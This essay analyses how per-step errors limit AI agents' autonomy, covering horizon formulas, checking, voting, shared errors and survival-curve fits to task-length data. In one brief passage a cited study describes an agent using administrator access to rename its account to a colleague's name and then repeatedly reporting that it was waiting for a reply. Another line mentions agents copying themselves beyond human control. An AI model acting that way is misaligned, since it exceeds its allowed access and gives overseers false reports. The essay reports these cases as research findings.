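# Forecasting AI agent autonomy from the history of reliability improvement

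## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, using a web browser or sending messages. Each action builds on the ones before, so one uncorrected error near the start can spoil everything that follows.

Even a small error rate per step can make an agent likely to fail at a long task. As an illustration, suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and nobody repairs mistakes. The agent would then complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, made the same point in early 2025 about a plan of 5,000 steps. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, he said that a 1% error rate "compounds like compound interest" over that many steps,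 until a correct answer is a matter of luck.

Some people conclude that agents able to work alone are a long way off. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, told Dwarkesh Patel that the 2020s and 2030s would bring a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He argued from self-driving cars that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the start, and that every further tenfold cut in failures takes as much work as the last. An earlier essay, *Humans are very reliable agents*, argued that self-driving cars had stalled while other uses of machine learning advanced quickly because researchers judge most models by their average performance, and a car needs far more than a good average.

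Others expect the gap to close within a few years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended the trend in the length of software tasks that agents complete and projected that agents would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, though they call this a naive extrapolation. Despite his point about compound interest, Hassabis said in May 2026 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could arrive in four years or sooner, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported. Karpathy's tone changed greatly in the four months after his interview with Patel, when he wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The post need not contradict his estimate of a decade, because that estimate was for agents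 that an employer would take on in place of a person, and coding is only one kind of work.

### The terms

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this and uses the working definition of an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is close to the definition above. For example, an agent might book a train journey by looking up the timetable, comparing fares, filling in the passenger's details and paying.

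A **step** is one action or decision within a task that can go right or wrong, such as choosing the travel date in the booking calendar. The size of a step is partly a matter of convention. One step could be a keystroke or a whole form, so an error rate "per step" means little without a stated step size.

**Capability** is what a system can do at least some of the time. **Reliability** is how dependably it does those things over repeated runs and changing conditions. An amateur darts player who hits the bullseye once in an evening has shown the capability, but a professional can hit it repeatedly, even in a noisy hall with borrowed darts. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, quotes an international standard that defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. The time and conditions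 have to be specified because a kettle that lasts five years in a kitchen may not last a month on a boat.

A **failure rate** is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a step, a task or a mile. The choice of unit affects how reliable something seems. For example, a printer that jams once in 500 pages will jam in roughly one of every ten 50-page documents.

**Exposure** is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. A diner who has eaten at a restaurant twice without getting food poisoning knows almost nothing about how safe the kitchen is, but would know much more after two hundred meals. Similarly, an agent's clean record over a handful of tasks is little evidence that it is reliable. The rarer a failure is, the more exposure it takes to estimate its rate.

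A **nine** is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. The word comes from counting the nines in a percentage, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but cuts failures from ten in a thousand to one in a thousand. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's book on running large online services, gives figures for a website with four nines, or 99.99%. It can be down for up to 52.56 minutes a year or, if it handles 2.5 million requests a day, fail on up to 250 of them.

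Researchers and engineers disagree about how much work each additional nine of reliability takes. Karpathy holds that every nine takes the same amount. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an article on their research into agent reliability, likewise expect the jump from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the jump from 99% to 99.9%. Google's engineers are more pessimistic about online services, where one improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the one before it. Part of that cost is spare machinery, and agents may not need an equivalent. The disagreement still matters for any forecast. If nines arrive at a steady pace, three more will take three times as long as one. If each is harder than the last, three could take longer than that, with no simple upper limit.

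A **time horizon** is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. If an agent succeeds on half of the jobs that take a bookkeeper an hour, and does worse on longer ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour. A stricter success rate, such as 80%, gives the same agent a shorter horizon. The measure comes from METR, the research organisation where Kwa and colleagues work, and people often misread it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hour describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs, which is usually much less, or how long anyone can safely leave it alone. A set of a thousand one-hour maths problems still counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

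### Two agents with the same score

An average success rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know. For example, two agents might each attempt the same ten office tasks every week and succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B can do all ten, but has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt.

The owner of A soon learns which two tasks to give to a person, and can then stop checking the rest. The owner of B has to check everything every week, because the failures occur on different tasks. Only about one week in nine passes without a failure. Yet B has the wider capability, since it can do every task on the list.

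Repeated attempts at the same task show the difference. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, reports both the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds (written pass@3) and the share on which all three succeed (pass³). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a consistency score instead. They take the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

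| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 80% | 99% |
| Success on all three attempts | 80% | 51% |
| Consistency score | 1.00 | 0.36 |

*Illustrative calculation for two invented agents. It assumes that B's attempts are independent of one another and that the success rates behind the consistency score come from many runs.*

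B looks far better than A when judged by its best of three attempts, but far worse when judged by whether it repeats its successes. Real agents mix the two patterns. METR describes some tasks on which an agent always succeeds, some on which it always fails, and some on which the result varies. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) observes that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, mostly treat a failure as a sign that the model lacks the ability, which is fair for A's failures but wrong for B's.

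Reliability involves more than consistency. Rabanser and colleagues add robustness (the agent still works when someone rewords the instructions or a tool breaks), predictability (its stated confidence matches its results) and safety, by which they mean only that its failures do limited damage. A count of errors can miss differences in damage. Google's engineers compare two faults in an address-book service, one that sometimes fails to display a profile picture and one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both might produce the same number of errors in a month, but only the leak would justify shutting the service down.

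The word "reliability" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Engineers who count nines use it for how often a system fails, which Rabanser and colleagues call "accuracy"; they use "reliability" for how an agent fails. They accept that the distinction would not matter with enough nines, and they say that agents acting alone where the stakes are high need three to five nines.

### Capable, dependable, trusted

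Forecasts of autonomous agents often treat three dates as one: when an agent can do a task at all, when it does the task dependably, and when people let it act unsupervised. Self-driving cars show how far apart these dates can be. Karpathy rode in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, in about 2014, and the drive was perfect. In the interview with Patel more than a decade later, Karpathy still would not call the problem solved. Driverless cars were by then carrying passengers, but Karpathy suspected, without inside knowledge of Waymo, that staff in remote centres were helping more than the passengers might think. If so, even the date when people stopped supervising the cars is hard to fix, because the supervisors have only moved from the car to a remote centre.

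*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker agent run alone if its job is simple enough. The paper sorts agents, from least to most autonomous, by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help.

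People's trust in an agent also changes with experience, even when the agent stays the same. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the figure passes 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions. Some of the increase may just be people changing a default setting that asks for approval every time. Anthropic, which sells the agent, concludes that agents could already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Rabanser and colleagues think people hold back because agents are not yet reliable enough. Familiarity will do much to bring unsupervised agents into use if Anthropic is right, but if Rabanser and colleagues are right, people will mostly learn from experience where agents fail.

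Part of the disagreement over timing disappears once the two forecasts are recognized as dates for different milestones. Kwa and colleagues forecast when agents will reach a 50% time horizon of one month. This is a milestone for capability, and an agent that reached it would still fail about half of its month-long tasks. Karpathy's decade ends with an agent that an employer would choose over an intern, which also requires dependability and trust. Both forecasts could be right, but they leave open how much time will separate the two dates and whether people will wait for agents to be dependable before trusting them.

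### Two older records, and two questions

Agents have existed in their present form for only a few years, too short a time to show how reliability usually improves between an impressive demonstration and unsupervised use. Self-driving cars and software testing have longer records. Self-driving cars are the nearest precedent because they learned a task from data, performed it impressively in demonstrations, and then had to become dependable on open roads while people decided when to remove the driver. Software testing is more general. Engineers have long recorded failures as they find and fix faults, and they have formulas for how the failure rate falls as they do so. *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) applied such formulas to disengagements, the moments when a test car leaves autonomous mode and a human takes over.

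Neither record transfers to agents without adjustment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that the established methods still apply, but that engineers must rethink what counts as stress, repair and exposure. Patel objected to Karpathy that carmakers spent years on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start, and that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that anything purely digital moves faster, but doubted that the models' common sense was as complete as Patel supposed. He also pointed out that driving is a single task, while software work involves a vast number of tasks.

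With these cautions, the two records bear on two questions. The first is how long unreliability delays autonomy, meaning how many years after an agent can first do a task some of the time people can sensibly leave it alone with that task.

The other question is whether unreliability makes the world safer in the meantime. It might, because the actions that Kwa and colleagues list as most dangerous, such as an agent developing weapons or copying itself beyond human control, are long and complex, and an agent that cannot finish long tasks could not complete them. But unreliability is less of an obstacle to an attacker, who may need only one success in a thousand attempts, than to a business that needs its accounts done correctly nearly every time. An unreliable agent can also cause harm that nobody intended, if it is right often enough that people trust it but still makes damaging mistakes.

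## How errors at single steps become failed tasks

The earlier figure of 37% for a 100-step task comes from a short formula. Under the same assumptions, if an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. The same equation gives the longest task that the agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, so the length is

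*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and calls *H* the horizon length. *H* is measured in steps, whereas METR's time horizon is measured in human working time.

| Success at each step | Steps at 50% task success | Steps at 80% task success | Steps at 99% task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
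| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,930 | 2,230 | 100 |

*Calculated from the formula, with its assumptions of independent steps, constant accuracy and no repair.*

Each extra nine of per-step reliability makes *H* about ten times longer, because *H* is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is almost exactly −(1 − *p*), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising *p* from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the errors and lengthens the horizon from 6.6 steps to 7.3. The same one-point gain from 98% to 99% removes half of the errors and doubles the horizon from 34 steps to 69.

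Each doubling of an agent's horizon takes a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last, such as from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. On a test made of single steps, progress would therefore seem to be running out, which is the illusion in the paper's title. The table also shows how much shorter tasks must be when the required success rate is higher. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, but it reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 10 steps.

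### Where the formula fits badly

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, that every step is essential and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents violate all four assumptions. Some violations make the formula's estimate of task success too high, and others make it too low.

If errors come in clumps, the formula underestimates the success rate. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but makes all of those errors in one run out of ten, would complete 90% of its 100-step tasks. If each step instead had an independent 1% chance of error, it would complete 37%.

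Errors do cluster in practice. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a small open model, gpt-oss-120b, on MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The task takes 196 calls to simple tools, and the model has to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. Seven of the long runs skipped the same rounds, 40 to 47 out of 64, and all seven failed. If the errors were independent, they would not keep occurring in the same rounds.

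The experiment also shows that small changes in *p* have a large effect on the success rate. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. On the better of two hosting services, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, or 62%, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs on that service never produced an answer, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy per call to about 99.2%.

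Many steps are not essential. An agent that opens an irrelevant web page loses only a little time. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop software, and marked 1,403 errors in them. Agents still completed the task in 21% of the runs in which they recovered from none of their errors. They recovered from 725 of the errors, about half, without outside help.

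So the formula works better if 1 − *p* is the rate of errors that matter and go uncorrected, which can be far below the rate of all errors. The assumption of constant accuracy is harder to fix by redefining terms. If accuracy falls during a task, the formula overestimates the chance of success.

### A test of execution alone

To test whether accuracy falls, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. A run counts as a success only while every total so far has been right.

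The first tests used open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which received one word per turn and answered without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones could also do a single step. The models made hardly any errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the difficulty came from keeping the running total up to date.

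Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, starting from whatever total the model had last given, so that an old mistake did not count twice. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. This could be partly because models handle long texts less well than short ones. To separate that from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

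With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, their accuracy dropped despite their size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a list of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another wrong total.

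Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. This may be because their training rewards correct results over likely text, or because the software deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the models start each turn without it. Models that do not reason before answering also became more accurate when they could see only the most recent turns.

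Deleting text does not always help, however. In the MD5 experiment, success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier working from the conversation. The model seems to have needed that working to keep track of where it was in the calculation.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Put into the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 9,800 steps, and Gemini's to one in about 540. (This calculation assumes constant accuracy within the turn.)

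Keeping a running sum is a very artificial task, and the scoring gave no credit to a model that noticed an earlier error and corrected the total. To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, the researchers read other people's records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, but warned that people can often disagree about which step was wrong.

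The models in that study date from 2025, but newer models still struggle with length. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its scores held comparatively steady when it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The software around a model can evidently change its horizon a great deal, and much of that software exists to repair errors.

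### Checking

If a check catches and corrects 90% of errors, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.1%, and the 50% horizon rises tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. In general, correcting a share *c* of the errors multiplies the horizon by 1/(1 − *c*). Most of the benefit therefore comes from correcting the last few errors, since the horizon only doubles when half are corrected but grows a hundredfold when 99% are.

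Without outside help, agents recover from well under 90% of their errors. In the recordings that Duan and colleagues studied, agents recovered from 55% of their errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, usually within two or three steps. The rate depends heavily on the model. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. If each recovery undid the error completely, those rates would multiply the horizon by 1.8 and 2.8. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps.

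Agents that recovered from all of their errors completed 60% of their tasks. Those that recovered from only some completed 18%, no better than those that recovered from none. Easy tasks probably account for some of the gap, because they make both recovery and success more likely. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if a single uncorrected error is often enough to make a task fail.

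One result conflicts with self-conditioning. After recovering from an error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of later errors of other types. Agents may be able to reuse a fix they have just found, or some types of error may be easy to fix every time.

Agents often have evidence of the errors they miss. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, and its visible symptom appeared much later.

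They also describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner on the company chat system where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, changed the name on its own account to Alex Turner, sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These 95 runs understate how well checking works in general, because the sample contains only failures and so leaves out any run in which an agent noticed an error and saved the task. The sample does show that an agent can have the information it needs and still not use it. Wang and colleagues think that a separate judge, whose only job is to read such evidence, could have caught most of the errors.

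A separate judge can also miss errors, especially in long tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find the first wrong step in a record of another agent's work. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the records. A checker that catches 90% of errors in short tasks may therefore catch fewer in long ones, where its catch rate matters most in the formula.

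### Retrying

Retrying a failed task can be very effective. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But someone or something has to recognise the success. A programmer can run a set of tests on each version of a program and keep the one that passes. Drafts of a market forecast come with no such test, so a user with ten of them can't pick out a good one in the same way.

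It also matters how soon the agent can recognise a failure. Suppose an agent with 99% accuracy per step faces a task of 690 steps, and the only check comes at the end. It would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Now divide the task into ten parts of 69 steps, with a dependable check after each. The agent has an even chance of completing each part, so it needs two attempts at each on average, and the whole job costs about as much as two full runs. (Both figures assume that the agent can start again from the last good point and that its errors are independent.)

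Restarting from a good point is harder for an agent than for most software. *AgentRewind*, a system by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), saves the agent's context together with the state of its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier moment and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. It completed more tasks than the alternatives they compared it with.

Two kinds of failure are hard to fix by restoring a saved copy of the agent. One is an action that has already affected the outside world. Restoring a saved copy cannot unsend an email, and Wang and colleagues note that under current systems a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. The other is a mistake in the plan itself, which an agent will probably repeat if it starts again from the same plan. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have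 been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs.

### Voting, and a million steps without an error

Voting needs no outside test of success. Several copies of a model attempt the same step, and the system takes the most common answer. If three copies err independently, each 1% of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Voting then raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300.

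Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

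Their system uses a separate call to the model for each move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next call. Nothing else carries over, so there is no long history to confuse the model and no record of earlier mistakes.

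For each move, the system collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), where *k* is the required lead. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, made an error on around one move in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing a million moves without an error, and a lead of three would give about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, which keeps the cost manageable.

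The system also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that the model's error rate rose to about 10% once an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a sign that its reasoning had become confused. With these measures, the system solved the whole puzzle without a wrong move.

One move came closer to failing. It took 18 votes, and the published answers suggest why. Two of the wrong answers came from reading one of the stacks from the wrong end, with disk 14 on top instead of disk 2. Both gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the system counted them as different answers and the wrong vote was split.

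The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every step is the same kind of task, with one right answer short enough for a program to compare votes exactly. The current position contains all the information the model needs. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work one out. Few office jobs are like this. Two competent agents asked to draft a contract would produce different texts, and comparing them would take judgment, which can be wrong.

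Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on dividing a task into small enough steps, and that some important tasks may not divide this way. In an early follow-up, agents also voted on how to split a problem into parts. They scored 100% on multiplying five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers, but these problems still have exact answers.

Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, gained little from voting on their running sums. A likely reason is that their voters all worked from the same long conversation, including any wrong totals in it, while Meyerson's system gave each voter a fresh, short description of the problem. A simpler explanation for some of their tests is that models without written working usually failed when they had to add two words in one turn, and a majority vote does not help when most voters are wrong.

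### Errors that voters share

Voting loses most of its benefit when even a small share of the voters' errors have a common cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard engineering model in which some failures affect all the voters at once and the rest are independent. If three voters are each wrong 1% of the time and a tenth of those errors are shared, the shared errors alone make the vote wrong 0.1% of the time. Independent errors that happen to coincide raise that to about 0.12%.

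| Three voters, each wrong 1% of the time | Error after the vote | Steps at 50% task success |
|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| A tenth of errors shared | 0.12% | 560 |
| Half of errors shared | 0.51% | 136 |
| All errors shared | 1% | 69 |

*Illustrative calculation. It counts any two wrong voters as a wrong result and assumes that the vote itself never fails.*

More voters would not help much. With a tenth of the errors shared, the error rate cannot fall below 0.1% however many voters there are, so the horizon cannot exceed 693 steps.

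Copies of one model share far more than a tenth of their errors on many tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave thousands of tasks to pairs of agents built on the same model. The two agents failed on 39% and 37% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, they would have both failed on about 15% of the tasks, but they both failed on 36%. In this experiment one agent passed its work to the other, which could have spread errors. But the agents also failed together when they worked separately, so passing on errors cannot be the whole explanation.

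Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar result with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program is correct. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. When they asked the same model several times, its errors were typically almost perfectly correlated, and a majority vote of three answers was barely better than a single answer.

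Meyerson and colleagues, by contrast, ran their model twice on 10,000 sample moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. The difference probably lies in the kind of error. On the puzzle, the model could find the right move but occasionally slipped, and a slip on one attempt did little to predict a slip on the next. When a model misunderstands a question, every copy will tend to misunderstand it. Pai and Xian saw a similar difference within one experiment, where voting removed most of the arithmetic slips but runs still failed because the model in charge lost track of its numbers.

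Using different models helps somewhat. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent with another model, the overlap in failures shrank but remained large. Choosing a model from a different company made no consistent difference. Li and Hai measured an average correlation of about 0.6 for unrelated open models. They calculate that if each voter is right 80% of the time, voting would still leave 21% to 90% of a single voter's errors at the correlations they found, however many voters took part.

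A majority vote among different models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so a reliable way to identify the correct answer would have led to a much higher score than voting did.

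Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read hazard warnings from chemical safety pages. The best model made no errors in 90 attempts, and a vote among all three produced one. That difference means little because the test covered only nine chemicals, but voting clearly protected against the weakest model, which made 30 errors. That protection may help someone who does not know in advance which model is best.

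Shared errors also weaken checking. Developers often build a reviewing agent from the same model as the agent it reviews, with different instructions. If both misunderstand a question in the same way, the reviewer will approve the mistake. A test that does not depend on the model's judgment, such as running a program to see whether it works, avoids this problem.

### What larger models can buy

A more general objection to expecting quick progress is that making neural networks larger reduces errors only as a power of the computation used, with an exponent below one. If the exponent were 0.5, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in errors, would take a hundred times as much computation as the one before. In ordinary computing, by contrast, if an algorithm that uses random choices is right two-thirds of the time, running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes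 the chance of error shrink exponentially. If the objection is right, agents will do astonishing things some of the time long before they do today's ordinary tasks with 99.9% reliability.

The horizon formula does not contradict this. Under the same exponent, a hundred times the computation would make the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues are right that small gains in accuracy can matter a lot, but those gains may still require much more computation.

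The objection is weaker when it considers sources of improvement besides model size. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers in one turn, while its reasoning version could add more than 100. This gain came from additional training and more computation when answering. Meyerson and colleagues achieved the exponential improvement that the objection says is missing with a small, inexpensive model.

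Voting doesn't correct errors that the voters share, though, and only slips are likely to be independent across voters. Most of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined began with a poor decision or an invented fact. More votes from the same model are unlikely to help much with errors of that kind, so progress has to come from better models or from checks against the outside world.

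## How success falls as tasks get longer

The horizon formula measures task length in steps, but nobody knows in advance how many steps a real task contains. METR instead measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and records how often an agent completes it. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. With enough tests, researchers can measure the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. To estimate the much shorter length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, they have to fit a curve to the results and extend it, so the estimate depends on which curve they choose.

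Two of the three curves in use come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machine parts last. Its central quantity is the **hazard rate**, the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. A marathon runner's hazard of dropping out is low in the opening miles and much higher near the end. For an agent, researchers measure time by how long a human would take to do the same work, as they do for time horizons.

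### A constant hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied it to METR's results. According to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, success falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and an agent's 50% horizon *h* is its half-life. The chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

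*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

This is the *p*ⁿ formula again, with time in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This is why an agent's ability to do one day's work doesn't mean it can do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

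If an agent's half-life is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds with probability *s* is *h* × ln *s* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about 1/4 rather than the predicted 1/3, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

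Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are made of many subtasks, all of which an agent must complete successfully, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

That explanation only works where longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes tests in which models answered questions about videos, and length made much less difference there. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks that would take a person from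 under five minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, the average score, which gave credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The curves in the rest of this section describe METR's tasks, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### A falling hazard

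The Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, lets the hazard change during a task:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

The scale *λ* is the task length at which success has fallen to about 37%, and the exponent *k* sets the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing car. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. With *k* at 0.6, the hazard an hour into a task is about a fifth of the hazard one minute in.

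In January 2026 another researcher fitted this curve to METR's data and found that *k* was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that the new analysis had convinced him that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

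Newer models had improved by increasing *λ*, which lowers the hazard at every point in a task, while *k* had stayed near 0.6 over the years. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower *k*, which would explain why its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Its *k* turned out to be similar to that of the other models, and Ord tentatively attributed the mismatch to noisy data.

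For the people METR hired to attempt the same tasks, *k* was only about 0.37, meaning their success rate fell unusually slowly on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better than agents at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Ord also suggested that the group mixed people of different abilities, and the most able kept the average up on long tasks.

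This difference in shape means that agents can be more reliable than people at some task lengths and less reliable at others. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates that GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's human participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, and less reliable on longer ones. The comparison probably overstates GPT-5's relative reliability, because METR thinks the participants had too little incentive to persist with long tasks.

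### METR's curve

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The model METR uses to relate success to task length comes from methods for scoring tests, in which a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. METR treats the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

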